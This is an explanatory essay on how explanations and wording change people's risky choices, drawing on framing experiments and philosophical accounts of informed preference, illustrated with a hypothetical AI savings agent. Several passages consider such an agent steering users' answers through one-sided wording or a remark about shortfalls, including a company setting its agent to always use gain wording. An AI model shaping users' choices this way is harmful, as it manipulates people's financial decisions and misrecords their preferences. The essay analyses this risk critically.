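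The researchers showed students their conflicting answers side by side and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. Students could change either answer, both or neither, and they revised their choices 46% of the time. To check whether students would change answers just because they were prompted, the researchers also showed them pairs that already agreed. Students revised only 1.9% of these.

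By the end of the second session, two to four weeks after the first, the inconsistency rate had fallen from 22% to 8%, and circular choices had fallen from 38% of possible cases to 5%. The researchers estimate that random error in students' choices fell by 70%. They found no systematic change in average risk aversion, although their estimate of it is imprecise.

Students may have changed their answers because they thought the researchers wanted consistency. The pairs that already agreed don't fully rule this out, because they gave students no contradiction to feel embarrassed about. Benjamin and colleagues accept that every method of this kind carries this risk. However, some students' choices depended on what else might have happened to them, which standard theory treats as irrelevant, and repeated reconsideration didn't reduce this inconsistency at all. This is some evidence against the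 explanation, because students who were only trying to please the researchers would presumably have fixed this inconsistency too.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, dealt with the objection differently. They first asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. If people accepted a rule, it determined some of their choices, with real money at stake. One rule would select A over C for anyone who had chosen A over B and B over C. People accepted sensible rules about 85% of the time. They accepted deliberately perverse versions, such as one that would select C over A, only about 10% of the time, so they weren't simply accepting every rule.

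Everyone then chose between gambles designed to make them break the rules. Wanting to follow a rule turned out to be no help in following it. When people's choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, the researchers showed them both, and they could change their choices, give up the rule, or leave the conflict alone. This is how they handled the 468 conflicts (a few did something else, so the rows don't all add up to 100%):

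| Rule | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice when the same question comes up again | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Don't switch because an option you hadn't picked disappears | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Don't choose in circles | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Don't switch when a part that both gambles share is replaced | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Don't switch when both gambles are mixed with the same third one | 34% | 16% | 47% |
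| Take the gamble that has better chances at every level of prize | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All conflicts | 47% | 13% | 37% |

Under the last of the six rules, a gamble with better chances at every level of prize is the better gamble. 90% of participants had accepted this rule, yet they left about half of the conflicts between it and their choices unresolved. Nielsen and Rehbeck can't tell whether people meant to break the rule or didn't understand why their choices broke it. Confusion is probably part of the explanation, because the three rules with the lowest revision rates all involve mixing probabilities.

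An agent that treats persistence as a sign of a firm preference may misread the user. Someone who sticks to an odd choice after an explanation may have thought about the explanation and disagreed, or may have found it too hard and moved on.

### Arguments that pull in both directions

Nielsen and Rehbeck's fifth rule has been controversial since 1952, when the French economist Maurice Allais presented a problem about it to Leonard Savage, the American statistician who had defended a version of it. Savage's choices broke the rule. After thinking about it, he concluded they were a mistake and changed them. Allais thought breaking the rule was reasonable.

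A lottery of 100 tickets poses the same kind of problem. In each question, you choose between a safer and a riskier set of prizes, then draw one ticket.

| Ticket drawn | Question 1, safer | Question 1, riskier | Question 2, safer | Question 2, riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | £3,000 | £4,000 | £3,000 | £4,000 |
| 21–25 | £3,000 | £0 | £3,000 | £0 |
| 26–100 | £3,000 | £3,000 | £0 | £0 |

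The safer prizes are appealing in question 1, where they guarantee £3,000, and the riskier ones are appealing in question 2, where you'll probably get nothing either way. Savage argues against choosing this way. Within each question, tickets 26–100 pay the same whichever prizes you choose, so he says they can't matter. If you cover up that row, the two questions are identical, and he concludes that you should answer them the same way. Allais replies that a guarantee is worth something in itself, and only question 1 offers one.

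In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave people an argument against whichever position they had taken and let them choose again. The most common pattern of choices still broke Savage's rule. The study had only 29 participants and used imaginary money, so a team in Germany later repeated it with 147 volunteers and real payments.

At first, 87 of the volunteers followed Savage's rule and 60 broke it. The 60 who broke it then read Savage's argument, and 32 of them (53%) switched to following it. The 87 who followed it read Allais's argument, and 33 of them (38%) switched to breaking it. In total, 65 people (44%) switched, but the number breaking the rule changed only from 60 to 61.

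The arguments did affect how people broke the rule. Beforehand, violations were split fairly evenly between the pattern Allais defended (safer, then riskier) and its reverse. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 people who broke the rule followed Allais's pattern. His argument had given them a reason to, and the reverse pattern has no well-known defence.

Each of these volunteers had read a reasonable argument for one side, and a large minority changed their answers to agree with it, though they had learned nothing new about the prizes or the odds. The experiment can't show what they would have chosen after reading both arguments. It suggests that an agent with a good argument for either answer could change many users' answers without saying anything false.

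### When the average stays the same

A company could miss the effect of its savings agent's explanations on users' answers if it only compared the average answer with and without them. In the German experiment, that comparison would have shown almost no effect, because people's answers moved in both directions. It might also have missed the changes at Cornell, where students revised nearly half of their conflicting choices without any detectable shift in average risk aversion. An agent that assigned each of these people a type could have assigned many of them a different one depending on whether it asked before or after these changes.

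Information about long-run returns and the descriptions of the cinema changed the average answers by making one option look better or worse to nearly everyone who paid attention. Pointing out a contradiction is different because it leaves each person to decide which of their two answers was the mistake.

The savings agent is most likely to change a user's answer by making a large correction to the odds or by showing ten-year results instead of one-year results. Both can turn a refusal into an acceptance for people with quite different attitudes to losses. Small corrections and extra details will mostly improve what users know without changing their choices, as decision aids seem to do for cancer screening. But the size of a correction depends on what the user already believed, so the agent can't tell whether a correction is large or small unless it first asks for the user's estimate.

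## Do answers change when the same facts are worded differently?

A framing effect is a change in people's choices when only the wording of the options changes. This differs from the effect of showing a user a fund's ten-year results, which usually tell them something they couldn't have worked out alone. Psychologists have studied framing effects since the early 1980s, mostly by describing the same options to two groups in different words and comparing their choices.

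### Two classic experiments

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programs, one safe and one a gamble, against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the safe program would save 200 people, while the gamble had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the safe program, while the gamble had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The programs are the same in both versions, but 72% chose the safe one when they read about lives saved and 22% did when they read about deaths.

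Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and that each extra life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, gives a standard estimate in which a gain of *x* feels like *x*^0.88. Saving 200 people for certain then scores 106, and a one-third chance of saving 600 scores 93, so the safe program looks better. If people count deaths instead, 400 certain deaths score 195 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths scores 186, so the gamble looks less bad. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this calculation leaves alone.)

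A savings agent can change the reference point in a similar way. Take the fund with a 10% chance of a loss and the account that pays £600, and again let *w* be how heavily the user counts losses:

| Reference point | Savings account | Fund | Who prefers the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's balance today | +£600 | 90% chance of +£2,000, 10% chance of −£3,000 | *w* below 4 |
| What the account would pay | £0 | 90% chance of +£1,400, 10% chance of −£3,600 | *w* below 3.5 |
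| The fund's good result | −£1,400 | 90% chance of £0, 10% chance of −£5,000 | everyone |

A user with a *w* of 5 refuses the fund under the first two descriptions, but accepts it if the agent says that the account "leaves you £1,400 short of what the fund will probably make" and the user comes to see it that way.

The other classic experiment was about medicine. McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many people out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would have died:

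| | Surgery, survival | Surgery, mortality | Radiation, survival | Radiation, mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports that 18% of people preferred radiation to surgery when they read survival figures, and 44% did when they read the same facts as mortality figures. The effect was as large among experienced doctors as among patients. Tversky and Kahneman think that cutting the risk of dying in treatment from 10% to 0% seems more impressive than raising the chance of surviving it from 90% to 100%.

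Mentioning deaths made people more willing to gamble in the disease problem, but here it made them less willing to choose surgery, the treatment with the immediate risk. An agent therefore can't correct for its wording with a simple rule such as "people take more risks when they hear about losses".

### How large is the effect?

The 50-percentage-point gap in the original disease problem is unusually large. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies of similar problems, in which 63% of people chose the sure option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss. A more recent project varied the subject, stakes, odds and layout, and found an average gap of about 26 points. If the two groups in such an experiment are otherwise alike, a gap of 22 points, as in the meta-analysis, means at least 22% of people would choose differently depending on the wording.

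The effect has replicated well. Psychologists often measure effects by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The effect had a *d* of 0.52 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and a survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries found an equivalent figure of 0.61. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments on moral judgments and found a similar *d* of 0.50, but also signs of publication bias.

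Other kinds of framing have weaker support. *Attribute framing* changes the wording for one feature of one option, such as describing beef as 80% lean instead of 20% fat. Kühberger describes a meta-analysis of attribute framing for food, in which positive wording greatly improved people's attitudes (*d* = 0.82) but hardly changed what they intended to do (*d* = 0.05). If the same is true of investments, the agent's wording will affect answers to "How do you feel about this fund?" more than answers to "Would you buy it?"

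### When people misread the numbers

People may take in different facts from two versions that state the same facts. In the cancer problem, the 32 people who have died within a year of surgery include the 10 who died during treatment. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, suspected that readers were adding these cumulative figures together. That would give totals of 108 deaths per 100 patients for surgery and 101 for radiation, so radiation would look safer over five years when it is actually more deadly.

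They first repeated the original experiment with 150 students in Milan. Surgery was chosen by 81% of those who read the survival figures and 20% of those who read the mortality figures. Students of medicine and statistics did no better than the rest. Several participants complained that the deaths added up to more than 100.

Macchi and Zulato then rewrote the mortality version to say that 10 patients die during surgery, 22 *more* within a year and 34 *more* within five years. They also made clear in the survival version that each group of survivors was part of the previous one. Surgery was chosen by 73% of people who read the new survival version and 71% of those who read the new mortality version. With only 45 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference of up to about 20 points, which is nearly as large as a typical framing effect. But in a larger online experiment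 that used only mortality figures, 17% chose surgery with the old wording and 68% with the new. About half of those who read the old wording said the numbers were wrong, compared with 11% of those who read the new wording.

So the most famous medical framing effect may be largely a comprehension problem. Other researchers who gave the deaths for each period separately disagree about whether the effect survives. An agent should ask the user which treatment leaves more people alive after five years before concluding anything from their choice.

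### Ways of writing a risk

A format can change people's choices without helping them understand, and a question with a right answer is the easiest way to tell. In another of their 1981 problems, Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices together, one between gains and one between losses. The pair of answers that 73% of them gave amounted to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The pair that 3% gave amounted to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose. When the researchers showed a new group of 86 people the combined odds and amounts, everyone chose the better pair. This format improved comprehension, because no taste for risk could justify the worse pair.

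Most choices have no right answer, so a test of wording has to check whether people understand the facts. Some common ways of presenting risk are easier to misunderstand than others.

A *relative* risk compares two chances, as in "this fund halves your chance of a loss". An *absolute* risk gives the chances themselves, such as 10% and 5%. With the £2,000/£3,000 fund, each percentage point of risk costs £50 on average, so halving a 10% risk is worth £250 and halving a 0.2% risk is worth £5. If someone would pay £100 for the safer fund but changes their mind on hearing that the original risk was only 0.2%, that is an information effect, because they have learned something new.

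Relative wording can change answers even when people have the absolute figures. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study of a vaccine that cuts the risk of disease from 20% to 10%. People found it less attractive when it was described as working in half of all cases than when it was described as giving complete protection against one of two equally common strains. The risk falls by the same amount either way, so better comprehension can't explain the preference.

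*Natural frequencies* are counts of cases, and they help most when someone has to combine several percentages. Suppose that 10% of funds lose money, and that a rating agency flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 funds, 100 lose money and the agency flags 80 of them, along with 90 of the other 900. So 80 of the 170 flagged funds lose money, or 47%. Many people who saw only the percentages would be tempted to say 80%. If a user gets this right after seeing the counts and becomes less afraid of flagged funds, the change comes from better understanding.

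When a question involves only one risk, the user has no probabilities to combine, so if they accept "10%" but refuse "10 in every 100", the format has only shifted their choice. Changing the number format also doesn't seem to remove the gain–loss effect. In the project with the 26-point gap, probabilities appeared as fractions, percentages or words, and the effect held across almost all of the variations.

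An *icon array* is a grid of figures, such as 100 figures with 10 shaded to represent losses. Users can count the figures and see the 90 gains and 10 losses together, which may reduce the effect of framing. In an experiment that Kühberger describes, the framing effect disappeared when the safe program in the disease problem was described as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". That experiment used words, and it's unclear whether people benefited from reading both frames or from not having to work out the missing number. A designer can also undo the benefit by making the 10 losses bright red. To check for this, the agent could ask users how many of the 100 figures represent losses, then see whether changing the colours still changes their choice.

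Wording also matters in *discrete choice experiments*, in which people choose repeatedly between options that differ in a few attributes, such as return and risk. Researchers estimate a weight for each attribute, and the ratio of two weights is the rate at which people trade one for the other. Suppose the weight is 0.5 for each £100 of return and −0.10 for each percentage point of "chance of a loss". People would then give up £20 of return to reduce the chance of a loss by one point. If the survey instead listed the "chance of a gain" and its weight was 0.06, they would give up only £12 for the same one-point change.

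The researcher can't tell from these two (invented) results which wording people understood better. To check, the researcher could include a pair of funds in which one has both the higher return and the lower risk. If more people pick the better fund under one wording, that wording is probably clearer. If equal numbers pick it under both, the £8 difference is more likely to be a shift in answers without a difference in understanding.

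### What comes to mind first

*Query theory*, which fits the view that people construct preferences while answering, is one explanation of why wording has these effects. It proposes that people evaluate options by asking themselves questions in sequence, such as "what's good about the safe option?" and then "what's good about the gamble?" The reasons they find first make later ones harder to recall, and the wording of a problem influences which question they ask first.

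Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020), in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, had people type their thoughts about the disease problem before they chose. Those who read about lives saved listed on average 1.2 more arguments for the safe program than for the gamble, compared with 0.4 more among those who read about deaths. The group that read about lives saved also tended to list the arguments for the safe program earlier.

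People might have made up their minds at once and then listed reasons to match. To test this, the researchers told over 500 other people which option to argue for first. When the assigned order matched the one the wording normally encourages, the odds of choosing the safe program were about six times as high among people who read about lives saved as among those who read about deaths. When people had to argue in the opposite order, the odds were only twice as high. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 27 papers and found a similar drop in the framing effect, from a *d* of 0.92 to 0.39, when researchers changed the order.

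The order of people's thoughts therefore explains a good part of the effect but not all of it. If an agent begins with what could go wrong, the user may start looking for more things that could go wrong, even if the agent then covers the advantages just as fully. But people in these experiments generated their own arguments, and reading an agent's list may affect people differently.

### What the choice of words gives away

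Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie proposed a more flattering explanation, *information leakage*. Speakers don't choose their words at random, so listeners can learn something from the wording. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, describe this as a rational interpretation of framing effects.

Imagine a human adviser who could call the fund either "90% likely to gain" or "10% likely to lose". Suppose advisers who like a fund use the gain wording 80% of the time, and advisers who don't like it use it 30% of the time. A client who starts out thinking that either attitude is equally likely should conclude, after hearing the gain wording, that the chance the adviser likes the fund is

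0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 73%.

After the loss wording, the same reasoning gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7), or about 22%. A client who trusts the adviser's judgment can reasonably be keener on the fund after the first wording. The stated odds are the same, but the client has also learned something from the wording about what the adviser thinks.

This makes the line between information effects and framing effects less clear than the definitions suggest. Query theory and information leakage can also both be true, since an adviser's apparent enthusiasm may be one of the first things that come to mind. Telling people that a coin toss had decided the wording could separate the two, because leakage should then stop while any effect on the order of their thoughts should continue.

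### When the speaker is an AI agent

The client's reasoning depends on the 80% and 30% figures, which describe how human advisers talk. An agent may choose its wording for reasons unrelated to the fund's merits, such as a template or the phrasing of the document it has just read. If it uses the gain wording equally often for good and bad funds, the calculation gives 50% whichever wording the user hears, so the user should ignore the wording. But a user with years of experience of human advisers may still read "90% likely to gain" as encouragement, which would be a mistake here even though it is sensible with a person.

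A company that sells funds could set its agent to always use the gain wording. The wording would be just as uninformative, but it would push every user who took it as a sign of approval in the same direction.

The agent's wording may also reflect a real recommendation. The user is then right to take notice, but their answer is weaker evidence of their own preferences. Someone who would normally refuse the fund may accept it because the agent seems to favour it. If the agent then records a high tolerance for risk, it has mistaken the user's trust in its advice for willingness to take risks. An agent that wants to recommend a fund would do better to say so openly, preferably after the user has answered.

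### Giving language models more to read

Language models also respond to wording when they make choices or give advice themselves. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, cite a study of seven models in which stating the same probability as a gain or a loss changed the type of advice in about a third of matched sets of high-stakes prompts. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and few were direct reversals. An agent that reads an upbeat brochure may therefore end up with a different recommendation as well as upbeat wording. (Whether an AI's explanation moves the person reading it is a separate question, which other experiments address.)

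In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand tested whether more information makes models less sensitive to wording. They used the disease problem and three similar ones, about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, each in a gain version and a loss version. The models either answered at once or first chose up to two, three or four of seven information cards to read, on subjects such as costs, timing and the worst case. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording:

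| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The gap was smaller with cards than without in 17 of the 18 comparisons. But the researchers had set 10 points as the largest gap they would consider unimportant, and they could be confident that the gap was below this in only two comparisons. For Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini, the gap grew again when the limit rose from two cards to four. The drop from no cards to two may also be partly due to the prompt, since models answered in one step without cards and in two steps with them.

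Even where the gap shrank, the models may not have become less sensitive to wording, because one-sided information can shrink the gap by pushing answers under both wordings towards the same option. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, and the models nearly always opened the one about the worst case. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time under gain wording, with or without cards, so its gap could shrink only if it made more safe choices under loss wording. Its share of safe choices under loss wording rose from 38% with no cards to 96% with four.

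The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash support this suspicion. Its gap fell from 27 points to 7, but the researchers estimate that loss wording cut the odds of a safe choice to about an eighth, both with no cards and with four. When a model is already almost certain to choose the safe option, even a large change in the odds barely changes the percentage. A fairer test would use cards that gave equally good reasons for each option.

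All six models answered without reasoning first, and the OpenAI versions date from 2024 and 2025. Chandramouli and Gernand cite another 2026 study, of 20 models, in which reasoning models were largely unaffected by gain–loss wording in risky choices. So agents built on newer reasoning models may not show the large gaps seen here.

In the human part of the study, 198 students saw each problem in only one version and decided for themselves how many cards to open. After opening at most one card, they chose the safe option in 69% of decisions under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. After two or three cards, the figures were 66% and 70%, and after four they were 67% and 61%. Reading more may have removed the effect, or the students who opened more cards may have been more careful to begin with. The gain problems also always came first and covered different subjects from the loss problems.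 Students opened all four cards in 54% of the gain decisions but only 34% of the loss decisions, perhaps because they were getting tired. To find out whether information reduces framing effects in people, researchers would have to randomly assign how much each person reads.

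## If an explanation changes the answer, which answer counts?

When a saver chooses a cautious option before an explanation and a risky one after it, the agent has to decide which answer to believe. One reason to pick the later answer is that the saver knew more by then. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about which preferences should count, because many of them think people are better off when they get what they prefer, yet people often prefer things by mistake.

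Suppose Anna and Ben are each choosing between a savings account that pays £600 and a fund that will either make £2,000 or lose £3,000. Both think the fund has a 50% chance of a loss, so they choose the account. The agent tells them that the chance is really 10%, and adds that the account "would leave you £1,400 short of what the fund will probably make". Both switch to the fund, and the agent's records for them are identical.

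But Anna counts a pound lost as two pounds gained, and Ben counts it as five. This is what they would choose with and without the remark about the shortfall:

| | Believes 50%, no remark | Believes 10%, no remark | Believes 10%, with the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | account | fund | fund |
| Ben | account | account | fund |

When Ben compares the fund with his balance today, it is worth 1,800 − 300 × 5 = £300 to him at the true odds, which is less than the account pays. The new fact was enough to change Anna's answer, but Ben switched only because the remark made the account look like a loss.

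### What would a fully informed person want?

One old idea is that the answer that counts is the one a person would give if they knew all the relevant facts. In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt developed a version in which people confront their desires with relevant information, repeatedly and as vividly as possible, and see which desires remain. He called this "cognitive psychotherapy", though it needs no therapist. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) discusses an example in which a Harvard professor with a job offer in Los Angeles should ask himself whether he'd prefer the new job after going through this process.

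Counting the informed answer is appealing because people can misunderstand what they are choosing. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. The marriage would make her miserable. Anna's first answer also rested on a misunderstanding, because she was turning down a fund that loses money half the time and no such fund was on offer.

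But an informed person may not need the same things as an uninformed one. Someone going to the cinema should look up the film times, but a fully informed version of them would already know the times and wouldn't want to look. Peter Railton's 1986 version of the theory avoids this problem by making the informed self an adviser. According to *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011), Railton's view is that something is good for me if my fully informed self, considering my situation, would want me to want it.

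At least for a savings agent, "fully informed" has to mean knowing the odds, not how the fund will actually perform. If Ben's adviser knew what the fund was going to do this year, he would recommend the fund in nine years out of ten and the account in the other. Anna's adviser would give exactly the same advice, so the agent would learn nothing about how Ben or Anna feels about risk.

Fumagalli (2025) defends a more modest standard of this kind in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. He distinguishes the "ideal" preferences people would have with complete information and unlimited intelligence from the "informed" preferences they can form with accurate information and careful judgment. He thinks only the informed ones are a plausible guide to what is good for someone, and that how much someone needs to know can depend on the person and the choice.

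### Three objections to the informed self

Velleman objects that the same facts can be presented in many ways, and that different presentations can produce different desires. In Ben's case, the agent could make either the £3,000 loss or the £1,400 shortfall vivid, and both descriptions are true. Telling Ben everything doesn't settle which description he should have in mind when he chooses.

Giving both descriptions is probably the best practical reply, but the agent still has to put one first. Adrian Piper raises a further problem in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, which is that repeating the same thought may weaken a desire by deconditioning. If Ben spent every morning for a month picturing the loss of £3,000, it might stop bothering him, though he'd have learned nothing after the first morning.

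Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. A LessWrong article co-written by crazy88 sets out his argument. Some lives can't be judged without living them, and living one life may leave a person unable to experience another without bias. The adviser would therefore have to live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But a life may look very different when the adviser suddenly remembers it alongside a hundred others, and the process might drive the adviser mad. Advisers from different times may also disagree. Ben at 35 and Ben at 64, both perfectly informed, could give opposite advice about the fund.

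crazy88 and the co-author suggest letting many informed versions of a person vote and bargain, an idea inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They also make a simpler point that helps the savings agent more. A *definition* of what is good for someone has to work in every case, but a *method* of finding out what they value can make some mistakes and still be useful. Sobel's argument is also much less of a worry for a one-year investment than for a choice between retiring at 50 and working until 70, because Ben hardly needs to live another life to imagine having £3,000 less.

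The third objection is that the informed self may be too different from the actual person for its wishes to matter to her. Rosati (1995) makes this argument in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, and Norlin (1995) explains it in a review. For example, a person might freely tell her friends their faults. Her informed self would need empathy she lacks to grasp how this feels to them, and she may not care what such an empathetic person wants for her. Norlin compares this to someone who hates chocolate, who needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants it.

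Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. Comparing licorice and peach ice cream is easy because eating either doesn't change your tastes. But an adviser who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness would have to change so completely between them that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

If Ben had lived through every stock market crash, he might not be frightened of losing £3,000. But he hasn't, and the loss might keep him awake at night. He can reasonably ask why the feelings of a more experienced version of himself should decide what happens to his savings.

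Norlin replies that these arguments only work if full information means all there is to know. If it means all that the person is capable of knowing, the adviser stays recognisable. Shemmer derives a similar limit from Railton's definition, arguing that the informed self can only reasonably want me to want things on the basis of information it could reliably convey to me. These limits bring the standard close to a good ordinary explanation, and they make Ben's informed answer depend on how much he can follow and how well the agent explains.

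Ben may also wish he were less nervous. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a master's thesis, Beaulieu discusses Rosati's complaint that these theories identify a person with their current motives and so leave out the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers by counting a person's ideals among their motives. The agent would then have to ask Ben whether he sees his caution as good sense or as a habit he'd like to lose.

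Even if the informed self makes sense, why should anyone defer to it? David Enoch, quoted in gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, objects that we check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no reason to fix it. Similarly, if Ben's answer creates his preference, as the constructed view holds, it isn't obvious what a better-informed answer would be more accurate about.

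Enoch's objection is weaker against Anna's correction than against Ben's. The fund's odds don't depend on what Anna believes about them, so correcting her beliefs makes her answer apply to the fund she'd be buying. In Ben's case, no comparable fact settles whether £600 is "really" a gain of £600 or a shortfall of £1,400.

### Setting aside mistaken choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2009) tried to judge what is better for someone from the choices that person makes in different conditions, without appealing to an informed self. If someone never picks the account when the fund is available, they count the fund as better for that person. If the choice varies with conditions that shouldn't matter, such as the wording, they treat which is better as indeterminate, unless the observer can set aside some of the choices as mistakes.

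Fumagalli quotes Bernheim's later definition of a mistake as a choice where the person misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with the information available to them, and would otherwise have chosen differently. By this definition, Anna's first answer was a mistake if the fund's odds were on a factsheet in front of her. If nobody had given her the odds, her answer is less clearly a mistake, but an economist could still reasonably drop it in favour of the answer she gave when she knew them.

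After the agent has corrected the odds, Anna's certainty equivalent for the fund, the sure amount she values equally, still depends on what she compares outcomes with. If she compares them with her balance today, it is 1,800 − 300 × 2 = £1,200. If she compares them with the fund's good result, a sure gain of *A* pounds is a shortfall of 2,000 − *A*, and the fund has a 10% chance of a £5,000 shortfall. These match when 2,000 − *A* = 500, so *A* is £1,500. Ben gets the same figure from this second comparison because the weight on losses cancels out.

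| | Compared with today's balance | Compared with the fund's good result | Fund or £600 account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | £1,200 | £1,500 | fund both times |
| Ben | £300 | £1,500 | depends on the comparison |

Anna's preference for the fund is unambiguous across these two descriptions. Ben would choose the fund under both descriptions if the account paid £200, and the account under both if it paid £1,600. With the £600 account, his choice depends on the description, so Bernheim and Rangel's method doesn't determine which he prefers.

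This seems to me a fair description of Ben, but it doesn't tell the agent what to do with his money. Bernheim accepts that his approach may not distinguish much when inconsistent choices are widespread. Fumagalli thinks they rarely are, and that a range is still informative. Ben's range runs from £300 to £1,500, which rules out some products but leaves many ordinary ones in doubt.

### Is there a consistent chooser inside?

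Some economists want to go further and recover a single consistent preference from inconsistent answers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call this *preference purification* in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They think it relies on a false picture of people, in which each of us contains a perfectly rational agent trapped in a psychological shell, and economists only need to remove the errors the shell adds.

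They use an experiment on coffee mugs to show what is wrong with the picture. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had been given the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. Having been given a mug is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, so the difference seems irrational, but that doesn't make either value correct.

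Better reasoning might not help either. Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary man called Joe, whose choice of food in a cafeteria depends partly on which dishes are displayed most prominently. They then imagine a SuperReasoner who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all the information ever published. They see no reason to assume that a cream cake's position on the counter would stop affecting him, because liking the look of the nearest cake isn't an error of reasoning.

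Two of the methods they describe would treat Ben very differently. Kőszegi and Rabin work out what a person would have chosen with accurate beliefs. This works well for Anna. For Ben, it selects the account, but only if the economist works from his answers without the remark about the shortfall.

Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor who must decide for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers conflict. They propose correcting for loss aversion as well, because they consider it a bias. For Ben, this would reduce the weight on losses from five to one. The fund would then be worth £1,500 to him, and the agent would buy it even though he hates losing money. Bleichrodt and colleagues would rather ask again when the patient can talk, as Ben can.

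Fumagalli replies to Infante and colleagues that economists can require preferences to be accurate and consistent without claiming that a consistent chooser already exists. Similarly, a teacher can mark an essay for contradictions without assuming that the student already had a perfect essay in mind. Beck's *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends a similar position, treating rationality as a standard for how preferences fit together, whatever process produced them.

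That reply preserves the idea of judging preferences, but it doesn't help much in choosing between Ben's two answers, because he could become consistent by always choosing the account or by always choosing the fund. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity, because the prices give an objective ranking, but Ben's two answers have no such ranking.

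### Experiences that an explanation can't convey

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes a different limit on what an agent can do. Paul argues that some experiences can't be understood from a description, however good, and that some of these also change what a person cares about. Having a first child is her best-known example. People who try to choose by imagining how it will feel therefore lack the information they need, and their values may have changed by the time they judge the choice.

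Losing £3,000 is much milder, and most people have lost something. Still, a saver who has never watched their savings fall may not know whether they'd stay calm or panic. The agent can tell them how often other savers sell after a bad year, but not how a loss will feel to them.

The saver might learn more from a trial with a small amount of money. But a one-year trial of this fund has a 90% chance of showing no loss, and losing £30 may feel very different from losing £3,000. If the saver answers more cautiously after a bad year, the agent also has to decide whether they discovered how cautious they already were or became more cautious.

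### Four ways to tell learning from being led

The agent can't see that Anna's loss weight is two and Ben's is five, so it needs a way to find out which of them would have switched without the remark about the shortfall. It could use four rough tests based on the arguments above.

The agent could show people both of their answers, remind them what it told them in between, and ask which answer they endorse after thinking about it. This fits the promise of Thaler and Sunstein, who advocate "nudging" people towards better choices, to make people better off "as judged by themselves". In the experiments on inconsistent choices, people who saw a conflict between their answers often revised one of them.

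Ben may still be thinking about the £1,400 when he reflects, and so endorse the fund for the same reason he chose it. The agent can admit that the remark might have influenced him, but Ben would then have to guess what he'd have said without it. Some people will also agree just to end the conversation. Anna might go back to her first answer because she is embarrassed that she got the odds wrong.

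A second test is whether the change lasts, so the agent asks again in a month. Fumagalli mentions economists who treat the choices people would repeat as evidence of their informed preferences. If Ben has forgotten the remark by then, he'll return to the account. But Anna may also return to it if she has forgotten the 10% figure, so when the agent asks again, it should restate the odds but not the remark.

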